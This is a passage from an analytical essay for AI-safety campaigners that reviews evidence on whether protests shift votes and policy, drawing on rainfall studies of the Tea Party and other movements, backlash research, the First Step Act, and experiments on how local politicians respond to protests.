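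Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may have reduced votes in ways besides lowering attendance. It may have lowered the morale of those who attended, and local newspapers in rainy areas ran about one fewer article on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20% to 25%. If low morale or reduced coverage lost votes directly, the calculation overstates each protester's effect. The simpler comparison in step 4 avoids this problem because it measures the total effect of good rally weather.

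If rain had happened to fall on counties that were already turning against Republicans, the rallies would look effective even if they had achieved nothing. Madestam and colleagues therefore tested whether rain in April 2009 "predicted" the results of the 2008 election, which it could not have influenced, and found that it did not.

Another difficulty is that a storm covers many neighbouring counties at once, so the 2,758 counties are not separate experiments. Madestam and colleagues therefore ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis as if the rallies had taken place on each of 627 other April days between 1980 and 2008, using that day's rain. Rain on those days should have had no effect on the 2010 election, so the results show how often chance alone produces a large difference.

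The estimated effect for the real date was unusually large, though less unusual than the standard calculations suggest. For the Republican vote share, 3.7% of the placebo dates gave a larger effect in the same direction, and 9.1% gave a larger one in either direction. The usual statistical formula would put the second figure at roughly 3%. The evidence is stronger when Madestam and colleagues combine all their outcomes. No placebo date then gave a larger effect in the same direction, and 2.9% gave a larger one in either direction.

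### What the Tea Party rallies changed

The table gives the estimated difference that a dry rally day made.

| Outcome | Difference in dry places | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population at the April 2010 rallies | +0.065 points | 0.070% |
| Share of population voting Republican, 2010 | +1.04 points | 15.0% |
| Share of population voting Democratic, 2010 | +0.14 points (indistinguishable from zero) | 12.8% |
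| Republican share of votes cast, by county | +1.55 points | 52.5% |
| Strong supporters of the Tea Party, October 2010 | +5.7 points | 12.0% |
| Democratic House members retiring before the 2010 election | +9.4 points | 4.7% |
| House members' conservative voting score in 2010 (0 to 100) | +3.2 to +4.3 | about 40 |

Republicans gained votes in dry counties but Democrats did not lose any, which suggests that the rallies mainly led people to vote who would otherwise not have. In a survey shortly before the election, people in dry districts rated their own likelihood of voting 6.7 percentage points higher. Opinions also seem to have shifted, since people there were more likely to oppose higher taxes on large incomes and to dislike President Barack Obama.

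The figure of 12.59 votes per protester is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Madestam and colleagues also estimate that the rallies produced between 3.2 million and 5.8 million Republican votes nationwide, which works out to only about seven per protester. Either number is large enough to imply that the rallies influenced many people who did not attend.

The most likely explanation is that the rallies built local organisations. Dry counties had about 13% more Tea Party organisers in 2010, and a dry day in 2009 roughly doubled the local crowd a year later. Many founders of local groups told other researchers in interviews that they had first met at a rally, which may explain these effects. Those groups then kept recruiting and raising money until the election.

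This finding is hard to reconcile with Lohmann's theory that a crowd matters because it reveals what people privately know. Rain is unrelated to what a district's residents believe, so anyone using turnout to judge their views should have allowed for the weather. Any mistake should also have faded as better information arrived, but Madestam and colleagues found no sign that the effect on House members' votes faded. They conclude that information cannot be the whole explanation. If they are right, AI campaigners should judge a protest partly by how many of its participants are still active months later.

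### The Women's March, Black Lives Matter and Earth Day

Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed the Tea Party study together with other natural experiments on protest. (Dickens dates the Tea Party's election to 2012, but the study concerns 2010.)

Larreboure and González estimated that each additional 1% of the population joining the 2017 Women's March raised the vote share of women candidates in 2018 by 12.7 percentage points. Favourable weather also raised turnout by about 0.4 points. Rain did not predict how many people marched, so they used an algorithm to pick a combination of weather measures that did. Dickens is wary of the added complexity. Choosing the measures after the obvious one has failed also increases the risk that chance patterns affect the result. In a stricter version of the analysis, the estimate fell from 12.7 to 9.6 points.

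Klein Teeselink and Melios applied the rainfall method to the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020. They estimated that each additional 1% of the population protesting raised the Democratic vote share in that year's presidential election by 3.3 points. But six of their nine placebo tests on other periods also produced statistically significant effects. Rain in the fortnight from 29 April, about a month before the protests began, had nearly the same apparent effect as rain during them. They suggest that a wet spring tends to lead into a wet June, which would make the earlier rain a proxy for the later rain. Dickens was not convinced and left the study out of the pooled estimates. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the protests moved votes.

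The study with the longest follow-up concerns the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970. Hungerman and Moorthy found that rain on that day predicted weaker support for environmental protection in surveys from 1977 to 1993. Support was 0.9 points lower overall, which could be chance, and a clearer 1.7 points lower among under-20s. Rain that day also predicted more birth defects between 1980 and 1988, presumably because it made demonstrations smaller and places with smaller demonstrations did less about pollution. The study did well on its placebo tests, in which rain on other days did not predict similar differences.

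The birth-defect result is statistically the strongest in Dickens's review, but it is harder to trace how a demonstration would lead to healthier babies. Of the five pollutants that Hungerman and Moorthy examined, only carbon monoxide showed a clear change, and two moved slightly in the wrong direction. The study also contains no election results.

### Dickens's pooled estimate

Dickens pooled the Tea Party and Women's March results and found that, on average, each additional 1% of the population protesting raised the favoured side's vote share by about 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. No protest in these studies came close to mobilising an additional 1% of the country, so the comparison between places with good and bad weather is easier to interpret. The pooled difference between them was 1.6 points. That figure uses the Earth Day survey result as a substitute for votes,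 which makes it a rougher estimate.

Researchers who find no effect often leave their results unpublished, and two or three studies are too few to show whether this has happened. Dickens therefore added a hypothetical study for each real one, with the same precision but an effect of zero, and pooled the results again.

| Pooled outcome | Published studies only | With an invented null result for each |
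|---|---|---|
| Change in vote share for each 1% of the population protesting | 11.95 points (p = 0.003) | 6.43 points (p = 0.11) |
| Difference in vote share between good and bad weather | 1.59 points (p = 0.001) | 0.80 points (p = 0.049) |

The *p* value is the probability of a result at least this large if protests had no effect. Adding the invented studies makes the effect per protester statistically insignificant and leaves the difference between good and bad weather barely significant. The test is deliberately harsh, since it assumes that half of all the research is missing and that every missing study found no effect.

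Dickens still puts the probability that protests work in certain contexts at 90%. That is reasonable as a claim that protests can work, although it rests on very few studies. Dickens also discloses donating to PauseAI's American branch in 2024 and hoping to find that protests work. The pooled estimates cover peaceful protests, and the review's only natural experiment on violent protests found that they lost votes.

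### Candidates, incumbents and policy

Protests may also affect who stands for office and how many votes they receive. Daniel Gillion and Sarah Soule compared local protests with the results of every congressional election from 1960 to 1990, scoring protests by ideology and by prominence, which included their size and whether police attended. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) reports that when a district had a wave of liberal protest, the Democrat's vote share was 2% higher and the Republican's was 6% lower. When the protest was conservative, the Republican's share was 6% higher and the Democrat's was 2% lower. In a two-party race, one side's gain should equal the other's loss, so the direction of these averages is more informative than their size.

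The chance that a strong challenger, such as someone who had already held elected office, would enter the race also rose from 20% to 50% as liberal protest became more intense. Gillion and Soule believe that protests show potential candidates that an incumbent is vulnerable. They found no similar effect on Republican challengers. However, they had no source of random variation in protest, such as rain, so voters' existing dissatisfaction with their representative could have caused the protests, the strong challenger and the change in votes.

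One of their examples is Abner Mikva, a liberal who ran in 1968 in an Illinois district that had seen 40 protests that year. He beat the sitting Democrat in the primary and then the Republican. Primaries could matter for AI too, because a Republican in a safe seat has little to fear from Democrats but might lose to a primary challenger who shares Bannon's views on testing.

The Tea Party study provides some causal evidence that protests can lead incumbents to retire. Democrats in dry districts were 9.4 percentage points more likely to retire before the 2010 election, while the study found no such effect among Republicans. But only about 12 of the 256 Democrats in the analysis (4.7%) retired, so a few personal decisions could have changed the estimate a great deal.

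Members who stayed also voted differently. Madestam and colleagues used scores from the American Conservative Union, a pressure group that rates members of Congress on about two dozen votes a year. In 2010, members from dry districts scored 3 to 4 points higher out of 100, or roughly one extra conservative vote. The average gap between the parties was about 85 points. The estimate combines Democrats and Republicans, so it does not show how much the movement's opponents changed their votes, and many of the bills would have passed or failed anyway.

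The evidence on policy is thinner than the evidence on votes. Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, reviewed the literature in 2022 and expressed low confidence that protests influence policy or policymakers' beliefs. Dickens agrees and writes that none of the natural experiments attempted to test those claims, which is a slight overstatement because Madestam and colleagues did test how incumbents voted. But a shift of one vote in 24 is far from enough to show that protests produce new laws, and none of these studies traces a protest's effect to a particular statute.

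### How much of this carries over to AI

AI campaigners would need much larger crowds than they have drawn so far. An average House district has about 760,000 residents. Shifting the vote there by one point would take around 640 protesters on Dickens's pooled estimate, or about 1,200 on the estimate that includes invented null results. Across all 435 districts, that means between 280,000 and 510,000 people. Both estimates come from events held across the country on the same day or within a few weeks, so a few hundred people gathering in one district alone might achieve much less.

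A shift of a point or two decides only close races, but it can matter to a president who depends on a narrow majority, and members in marginal seats may react to the risk of losing before anyone votes. The Tea Party is an encouraging precedent because it faced a government that opposed its aims, and its side won the House within nineteen months. However, Obama remained president and could veto whatever the new House passed. Trump likewise remains president, with the same veto power, after the November 2026 midterms.

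Tea Party supporters also knew which party to vote for. Someone who wants AI rules may not, since both parties include politicians who have called for them and politicians who oppose them. A rally that raises turnout among such people could split their votes between the parties. The Townsend Plan dealt with this by endorsing individual candidates, and American movements have often used voting records to decide which politicians to help or oppose, partly to avoid losing members who support the other party. That approach seems better suited to AI, but the evidence for it comes from the pension studies and is weaker than the rainfall evidence.

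Dickens points out that all these protests were large, nationwide and American, and that their aims cannot have been far outside mainstream opinion. Slower AI development probably meets that last condition, given the polls, but a complete halt may not. People are also more likely to agree with a cause than to treat it as a priority, and the Tea Party study suggests that rallies worked largely by getting people who already agreed to act. If so, a mass protest would be most likely to move the many Americans who are uneasy about AI but vote on other issues.

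## The view that public pressure backfires and quiet work does better

The Tea Party rallies won votes for Republicans, but people who favour quiet work worry mainly that a movement that helps one party gives the other a reason to oppose it. They argue that few politicians or voters have time to study AI policy, so most judge a proposal partly by who supports it. A public campaign against a hostile government tends to attract that government's opponents first. The government's supporters then associate the proposal with the other side and reject it out of loyalty. A loud campaign also prompts the industry to start spending money to defend itself. On this view, advocates would do better to bring officials a policy that serves the government's aims, avoid publicity and let the president take the credit.

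The view combines two claims that need separate evidence. Public pressure could provoke a backlash without quiet work achieving anything either.

### A protest that raised a president's ratings

In September 2023, activists in Ghana marched towards the official seat of President Nana Akufo-Addo to protest against high prices, poor public services and corruption. Yeandle and Doyle (2025) happened to be running a survey on another subject at the time, which they used in *Protest and Incumbent Support*. The interviews ran from 18 to 29 September and the protest from 21 to 23 September. Because the protest did not affect when anyone was due to be interviewed, they could compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after.

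Respondents rated their trust in the president and their approval of his work on scales from 1 to 4. Before the protest the averages were 1.65 and 1.69. Afterwards both rose by roughly 0.15 to 0.25 points. The increase came from people who had voted for the ruling party at the previous election, whose ratings rose by about 0.6 points. Opposition voters' ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale and did not change.

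Yeandle and Doyle think that disillusioned government supporters took the protest as an attack on their own side and rallied to its defence. They did not measure how strongly people identified with a party, so this is an interpretation. They tested some rival explanations. The first day of the protest was a public holiday in honour of Ghana's independence leader, which might have made people feel more patriotic, but a 2017 survey covering similar dates showed no such rise. More of the later interviews were with city dwellers, but they tend to view African governments less favourably, which should have lowered the ratings.

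The last interviews took place only six days after the protest ended. The ruling party lost the presidency in a landslide in December 2024, so any rally in support for it was either brief or too small to change the result. An earlier study of 13 African states, which Yeandle and Doyle cite, found the opposite, that people close to protests came to trust their leaders less.

The Ghana study does concern advocacy, but it measured opinions of a president rather than of the protesters' demands. An AI protest could make Republicans like Trump more without changing their views on model testing. The target probably matters too. The Ghanaian protesters called the president's residence the house of a thief's child, whereas Trazzi's hunger strike targeted a company. A Republican who distrusts technology companies has little reason to feel attacked by a protest outside one.

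### Violent protest and the 1968 election

The best-known American evidence of backlash is political scientist Omar Wasow's study of Black-led protests in the 1960s and early 1970s. Wasow compared presidential voting in counties that had a protest within 100 miles in the previous two years with voting in counties that did not. In counties where at least 90% of residents were white, nearby nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

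Wasow also used rain to estimate the effect of protests, as the Tea Party study did. In April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King, 137 violent protests broke out across the country, nearly all within a week, and rain that week made them less likely. Wasow estimates from this that a violent protest nearby reduced the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points in November. Rain earlier or later in the month, when there were few protests, had no clear relationship with the vote. But a simpler comparison of counties near and far from the same protests gives a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

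Wasow then simulated the 1968 election without those protests. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations. Wasow assumed that all the votes Humphrey regained would have come from Nixon, and none from George Wallace, the segregationist third-party candidate.

Newspaper coverage helps explain why violent and nonviolent protests had different effects. Front pages carried more headlines about civil rights after nonviolent protests, even when police were violent toward the marchers, but the headlines were about riots when protesters were violent.

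Wasow's results are therefore evidence against violence and for peaceful protest. The political scientist Ryan Enos urges caution about applying even this to the present. He points out in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots took place near the peak of the century's racial tension and did far more damage than recent unrest.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied how American state legislatures respond to mass shootings (summarised in the UCLA Anderson Review). They compared a state's gun bills and laws in the year after a shooting with those of other years and other states. Legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills after a shooting. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose steeply. Democratic legislatures showed no clear change in the laws they passed.

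The study measured the effect of shootings, not of gun-control campaigns, though people sometimes cite it as proof that such campaigns backfire. It shows how a hostile legislature interprets an event. A legislator who believes that armed citizens stop attackers can see a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns.

Officials could treat an AI disaster the same way. A cyberattack carried out with a foreign AI model might persuade the White House that American companies need to build stronger models faster. The response to Mythos suggested that officials find incidents more credible than crowds, but they can accept that an incident happened and still draw the opposite conclusion from the one campaigners want.

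Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that better organisation would give gun control well-informed champions with specific policies to promote each time the issue made news, which does not support staying quiet. The same article gives a clearer example of backlash, though against laws rather than protests. As states passed new gun restrictions, more than 400 cities and towns adopted resolutions opposing their enforcement.

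### How conservatives came to support prison reform

Evidence that quiet work succeeds comes mostly from case studies, and one of the best documented is the First Step Act, which Trump signed on 21 December 2018. The act shortened some federal drug sentences and let prisoners who completed rehabilitation programmes serve part of their time at home or in a halfway house. Trump had campaigned on law and order, and Jeff Sessions, his attorney general for most of the time before the signing, opposed reducing sentences.

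Republicans had won elections for decades by promising more prisons. Washington Monthly's *The Conservative War on Prisons* (2012), by David Dagan and Steven Teles, traces how some of them changed their minds. A central figure was Pat Nolan, a Republican legislator in California who had helped pass some of the country's harshest sentencing laws. He went to prison in the 1990s after a corruption case, then took charge of policy at Prison Fellowship, an evangelical ministry to prisoners.

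Nolan began with causes that religious conservatives could support without seeming soft on crime. The first was prisoners' freedom to worship, which Congress protected in 2000. The second was preventing prison rape. Congress unanimously passed a law on it in 2003, and Sessions was one of its two leading Senate supporters. The third, in 2007, was funding to help released prisoners settle back into society, which was harder to win support for. Nolan meanwhile brought together conservatives with no religious motive, including the anti-tax activist Grover Norquist, who argued that prisons deserved the same suspicion as any other expensive government service.

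Liberals worked with these conservatives, but mostly out of sight. In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, the announcement of Dagan and Teles (2015), Dagan describes the cooperation as "very discreet", because open contact would have damaged the activists' credibility with their own side. The two camps never agreed on why prisons were bad, with liberals objecting to racism and conservatives to big government.

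Teles and Dagan argue in *Prison break* that tight state budgets, the usual explanation for the shift, played only a small part. They put more weight on Republicans' growing hostility to government, the involvement of evangelicals and the declining electoral value of being tough on crime. Crime had fallen since the 1990s, and Democrats had adopted harsh policies of their own, so a Republican who changed position had less to fear from voters.

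Even with this groundwork, the bill needed a supporter inside the White House. Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, whose father had been in federal prison, took it up. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), he lobbied reluctant senators, including the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, and called conservative commentators who might have turned their audiences against it. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, insisted on the sentencing changes. Hopwood (2019), in *The Effort to Reform the Federal Criminal Justice System*, attributes Grassley's success to the goodwill he had earned by getting Trump's judges confirmed. The Senate passed the bill 87 to 12 (Brennan Center).

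Hopwood had been in federal prison and advised the White House on the reform, so he knows the subject well but has a stake in it. He believes that the left-leaning groups which refused to support a bill without sentencing reform had little effect on the decision to include sentencing reform, which favours the view that quiet work does better. Yet he also credits decades of open advocacy, including bestselling books, grassroots organising and former prisoners who spoke at rallies, with giving members of Congress political cover. Politico's *House clears Trump-backed criminal justice reform* (2018) lists Kim Kardashian, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Koch brothers' conservative network among those who lobbied for the bill that year, so the campaign was not quiet.

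So the case shows that advocates can win a law from an unsympathetic administration if respected members of its own side make the argument. Public campaigning went on at the same time, so we can't conclude that it would have failed. The law was also limited. Hopwood calls it the best federal reform of his lifetime, but says it "hardly scratches the surface of mass incarceration".

Campaigners for AI rules lack several of these advantages. Nolan's work took about twenty years, and few people who fear advanced AI think they have that long. The Koch network, one of the richest groups on the right, supported prison reform, whereas much of the money in AI belongs to opponents of regulation. Trump could sign the First Step Act without giving up anything he valued, but he regards binding AI rules as a threat to American victory over China.

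### Whether AI safety became a partisan cause

The commentator Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, argues that politicians already associate AI safety with one party. In 2023 few politicians knew much about AI, and they welcomed expert briefings that included warnings. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, repeatedly met prominent safety advocates, then hosted an international safety summit and set up a government institute to test models. By early 2025 politicians had opinions of their own, and many on the right remembered safety as a form of Biden-era regulation. Leicht writes that a Republican's first reaction to a new argument, however good, is to ask whether the other side wanted the same thing last year.

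Leicht thinks the label tied AI safety closely enough to the Democrats that it suffered when they lost power, even though the issue wasn't important enough to them to benefit automatically when they won power back.

If Leicht is right, AI safety got its partisan label from successes that experts won by talking to officials in private, above all Biden's executive order, rather than from street protest. Republicans disliked the order because Biden had signed it. Quiet work can therefore tie a cause to a party as firmly as a march can, if advocates work only with the party in power and use a route that needs no votes from the other. The conservative prison reformers avoided this by getting Republican sponsors for each bill.

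The label also seems less fixed than Leicht feared. Bannon and his fellow signatories asked Trump for compulsory testing in May 2026, and some Republicans in Congress helped defeat preemption. But Sacks still used the word "doomers" against Trump's own draft order, apparently expecting it to work.

### Offering a government something it wants

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone suggests three areas where AI safety overlaps with a reluctant government's priorities. Whittlestone advises on AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

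- Defensive technology: a government that wants growth can fund AI tools that also reduce danger, such as faster vaccine development against engineered diseases.
- Knowledge of what models can do: officials need it for national security and for spotting commercial opportunities, as well as for safety.
- Preparation for a crisis: no government wants to be caught out by an AI-assisted attack on its power grid.

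She insists that the overlap must be real and warns against disguising safety measures as something else. She wants different groups to pursue both this approach and public persuasion, and to have legislation drafted for when an incident makes politicians more interested.

Some advocates have started to talk about AI security because the word "security" appeals to Republicans. Leicht expects officials to notice that the same people are asking for the same policies, and says advocates will have to give up some old demands to get officials to listen. He also warns against "poisoned wins". If safety groups back a broad state AI law or join forces with opponents of data centres, he argues, their enemies will blame them for everything that goes wrong with the law or the alliance.

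Leicht accepts that quiet work is most likely to succeed on the measures that matter least to people who want a halt. Congress passes some bills quietly with votes from both parties, but usually when they cost little and neither party sees an advantage in a fight. Strict limits on frontier AI would be expensive for powerful companies and easy to portray as a gift to China.

Advocates can also appeal to parts of the president's coalition that have their own reasons for concern. The prison case suggests how this might work with religious conservatives. Tony Perkins, who leads the Family Research Council, a Christian lobbying group, told Washington Monthly that prisoners were still human beings "created in the image of God". He thought that churches' work inside prisons had helped believers to see them that way. A similar appeal on AI would probably start with something congregations have seen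 firsthand, such as a child's attachment to a chatbot, and raise loss of control later. It would also need a messenger like Nolan, whom conservatives trusted because he had once held the opposite view.

The May 2026 letter came from populist conservatives whose loyalty to Trump was hard to question, so his advisers could not dismiss it as a Democratic demand. But the signatories published it, which suggests that who applies pressure may matter more than whether they do it in private.

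### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over the previous couple of years. Within two days police also arrested two people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house.

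PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned the attack, but many social media users with no link to the movement celebrated it.

People who favour quiet work can argue that telling the public AI may kill everyone will eventually lead somebody to violence. The movement has had to deal with violent language before. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted his words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the work shut down.

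Transformer argues the opposite, that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. It compares AI campaigners to climate campaigners, who have warned of catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. One case is not enough to decide between these accounts, and the man's 34 messages in an open forum do not show that the forum radicalised him.

Wasow's figures describe violence by groups of protesters, so they cannot be used to predict how an attack by one person would affect public support. His point that newspapers write about disorder after violence is more useful. Campaigners then spend their time condemning the violence instead of discussing their demands. An AI advocacy group therefore has a practical reason to forbid violence and say so often, as PauseAI does, whatever it thinks about protest in general.

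### Objections to relying on quiet work

Quiet work needs an official who will listen. Prison reformers had Kushner. A sentencing bill with support from both parties had been stuck in the Senate since 2015, and many reformers expected to spend Trump's term on the defensive until the White House took an interest in 2018. AI safety groups may have a partial equivalent in Bessent, who favours modest voluntary guardrails, but advocates cannot create such an official, and he can leave office or lose an argument.

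Even a willing official may agree only to what the government already wanted. Dagan and Teles accept this as a condition of unlikely alliances, and their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network tells reformers on both sides to be ready to take less than they want. The June 2026 order on model testing fits the pattern, since it dealt with cyberattacks but not campaigners' wider fears. Advocates who count such an order as a success for quiet persuasion have to show that officials would have done less without them.

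The industry can work quietly too, and it has better access. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks needed one night to stop Trump from signing the earlier version of that order. A safety group that stays out of public view has to compete with them on access, where it is weakest. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own.

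Secrecy has also reduced trust in the movement. Transformer describes a survey, conducted two years earlier, of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes. Insularity was among the main complaints. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, observed that outsiders find it hard to tell whether people working behind the scenes are serving the public good or seeking power.

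Leicht argues that a popular movement might lose sight of the danger it was meant to prevent. People mobilise over jobs, children and data centres, he says, and the resulting laws may do nothing about catastrophic risk. He would rather protect the experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, both of which a badly run movement could damage. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that take part will decide what the law covers.

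PauseAI US holds that a group can campaign publicly without taking sides, and calls itself "avowedly bipartisan". After Trump's second election victory, it said it would protest and lobby for a pause whoever held office, but would adjust which politicians it lobbied and which misconceptions it tried to correct. In response to the suggestion that an administration focused on defence and China would be harder to persuade, the group said this made its presence more important.

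A government can accuse a group of being partisan however carefully the group chooses its message and allies. The organisers of the Ghanaian protest belonged to no party, and Yeandle and Doyle found no evidence that the opposition had helped to organise it. A spokesman for the ruling party still said that the opposition's presidential candidate had arranged it. PauseAI's best protection against a similar accusation is probably to have well-known Republicans speak at its events, which would make the accusation harder to believe.

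## Whether politicians respond to people they disagree with

Politicians can easily justify ignoring a protest they think comes from their opponents. Researchers have tested how far politicians do this, mostly by describing invented protests to local councillors and asking how they would react. Other studies track real votes, laws and party programmes, where politicians have more at stake but causes are harder to identify. None of these studies is about AI.

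### A school protest in Sweden

The most direct test of how ideological distance affects politicians' responses comes from Sweden, where families can choose between public schools and independent ones, most of which are run by companies for profit. The right generally supports this system and the left generally opposes it. In *Asymmetric Responsiveness*, Leuschner (2024) asked 1,124 local politicians between November 2023 and January 2024 to imagine that 100 residents had gathered peacefully in their municipality to protest about schools.

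Each politician read one version of the story, chosen at random. In the left-wing version, the protesters opposed school choice and wanted more money for public schools. In the right-wing version, they wanted more choice and more money for independent schools. Leuschner also varied the protesters' age and sex, and whether they came from a neighbourhood of mostly Swedes or mostly people with a migration background. The politicians then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to do each of the following:

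- suggest a personal meeting with the protesters
- take the matter further in their own party and get colleagues to listen
- try to put it on the agenda of the local assembly.

The study's responsiveness index is the average of the three ratings. Left-wing politicians scored 1.15 points higher on it for left-wing protesters than for right-wing ones, a large difference of slightly more than one standard deviation. Right-wing politicians scored only 0.29 points higher for their own side. The study's main estimate of how much shared policy preferences matter is the sum of these two differences, 1.44, so it does not measure the penalty that any one politician imposes on opponents.

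| Reaction | Left-wing politicians' extra response to left-wing protesters | Right-wing politicians' extra response to right-wing protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a meeting | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Raise it within the party | 1.77 | 0.35 |
| Put it on the assembly's agenda | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Index (average of the three) | 1.15 | 0.29 |

Politicians in both camps were fairly willing to meet people they disagreed with. They discriminated against them much more when responding would have involved colleagues or the assembly. An AI group that gets a meeting with a hostile legislator therefore learns little about whether the legislator will act afterwards.

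Right-wing politicians may seem more even-handed in the table mostly because they were less interested in protests overall. Leuschner's estimates imply an average score of about 3.8 for left-wing politicians facing left-wing protesters, and about 3.1 for right-wing politicians facing right-wing protesters. For protesters from the opposite side, the averages were about 2.7 and 2.8. The two camps therefore treated their opponents almost alike, but differed in how much they favoured protesters from their own side.

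Much of this difference came from the Moderate Party, a conservative party that historically represented Sweden's economic elite. Its politicians were less responsive than those of every other party in the comparison. They were also the most sceptical of protest, averaging about 2.4 out of 5 when asked whether protests are useful for local decisions, compared with 4.3 in the Left Party. Leuschner concludes that right-wing politicians respond less because they think less of protest as a way of influencing policy. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the experiment could not vary politicians' opinions of protest.

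The wording of the right-wing demand may also have contributed. A politician can support school choice without wanting to spend more on independent schools. Leuschner doubts this explanation, because the Moderates were the party most opposed to banning for-profit schools and still responded least to the right-wing protesters.

Party is only a rough guide to what a politician thinks about one issue, so Leuschner also measured distance using an earlier survey, in which 961 of the same politicians had rated a ban on for-profit schools from 1 (strongly in favour) to 5 (strongly against). Her estimates imply that the strongest supporters of a ban scored about 1.2 points lower for right-wing protesters than for left-wing ones, while its strongest opponents scored about 0.9 points higher. These figures are approximate because she fitted a straight line through the answers. The two sides look much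 more alike by this measure than by party.

Politicians who neither supported nor opposed a ban responded about equally to both protests. This may be the most useful finding for AI campaigners. Both American parties have supporters and opponents of AI rules, and an undecided legislator should be much easier to interest than Trump, who has already taken a side.

Leuschner varied the protesters' demands but gave no information about how they voted. The study therefore can't show whether a politician would listen to an unwelcome demand from supporters. It cites two earlier experiments that each cover part of the question. Patrik Öhberg and Elin Naurin found that Swedish politicians responded less to e-mails whose demands went against their party's position, even when they had strong personal reasons to respond. Lior Sheffer and colleagues had legislators in five countries play bargaining games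 and found that they offered more to people who supported their own party. Neither experiment tested an unwelcome demand from friendly senders, such as the letter Trump's allies sent him in May 2026.

In Sweden, sharing a politician's age, sex or migration background made no clear difference to how politicians responded, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference. If that holds elsewhere, an AI advocacy group gains more by fitting its demand to a legislator's existing commitments than by finding a spokesperson who resembles the legislator.

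Trump may also differ from the conservatives in the study. Leuschner had too few respondents from the Sweden Democrats, a populist radical-right party, to analyse them separately. She suggests that such parties might be more receptive to protest than other right-wing parties, because they claim to speak for ordinary people and some have ties to protest movements. Trump resembles them more than he resembles a Moderate councillor, so the Moderates' low scores are a poor guide to how he would react to protests by his own supporters.

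### Which protests politicians take up

Campaigners can't easily change how far a politician is from them, but they can choose how to protest. In *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, Leuschner (2024) asked 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels about an imagined protest over affordable housing. She varied three of its features at random:

- Size: 10 or 500 people took part.
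- Conduct: the protesters chanted peacefully, or some of them squatted in an abandoned house and disturbed the neighbours.
- Demand: they asked the politician to turn a vacant office space into affordable housing, or just to resolve the housing crisis.

Peaceful conduct raised the politicians' average score by 0.25 points on an index of listening to the protesters, meeting them and raising the issue within the party. Neither size nor a specific demand had a clear effect on the index. When a protest had 500 people, politicians were more likely to discuss it with party colleagues, but also more likely to want police to secure the site and arrest anyone causing a disturbance.

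As in Sweden, right-wing politicians were less responsive overall. They also cared more than other politicians about good behaviour when deciding whether to listen. Left-wing politicians were about as willing to listen to the squatters as to the peaceful protesters.

Leuschner thinks politicians respond to protests where they expect to find their own voters. The politicians she asked guessed, on average, that 29% of the protesters had voted for them or would. They guessed higher when the protest was peaceful, but a large crowd raised the guess by only 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. Squatting is a tactic associated with the left, so left-wing politicians may have taken it as a sign that the protesters were on their side. If an AI group uses disruptive tactics, this will probably hurt its case more with Republicans than with Democrats.

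An earlier Belgian experiment had a different result for protest size. Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017) showed altered television news reports of a demonstration to national and regional politicians. The versions differed in how well the protesters behaved, whether they agreed with one another, how many there were and how committed they seemed. The protesters' agreement and numbers had the most effect on the politicians' opinions and intended actions. They found no evidence that these features had more effect on politicians who were already sympathetic, although those politicians were more favourable overall.

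The two experiments are hard to reconcile fully. Leuschner suggests that local politicians may have thought it impractical to meet 500 people. That concern would matter less to a national politician deciding what position to take. If so, Wouters and Walgrave's result is the better guide to Congress, and small AI protests are at a disadvantage there.

The Belgian study's finding on agreement among protesters is awkward for AI campaigners, whose demands range from a total halt to modest testing rules. It need not conflict with Battaglini and Bénabou's theory that groups are more believable if they don't always lobby together. The Belgian politicians saw protesters who disagreed at a single event, but a group can decline to back a particular bill without contradicting its allies in front of the same audience.

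### What representatives did after real protests

Votes are better evidence of politicians' behavior than survey answers are. *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest* (Gause 2020) studied votes in the US House of Representatives from 1991 to 1996. Gause used the New York Times to identify protests about civil rights, minority issues and civil liberties. For each protest, Gause found the next relevant vote on passing a bill and recorded whether representatives voted as the protesters would have wanted.

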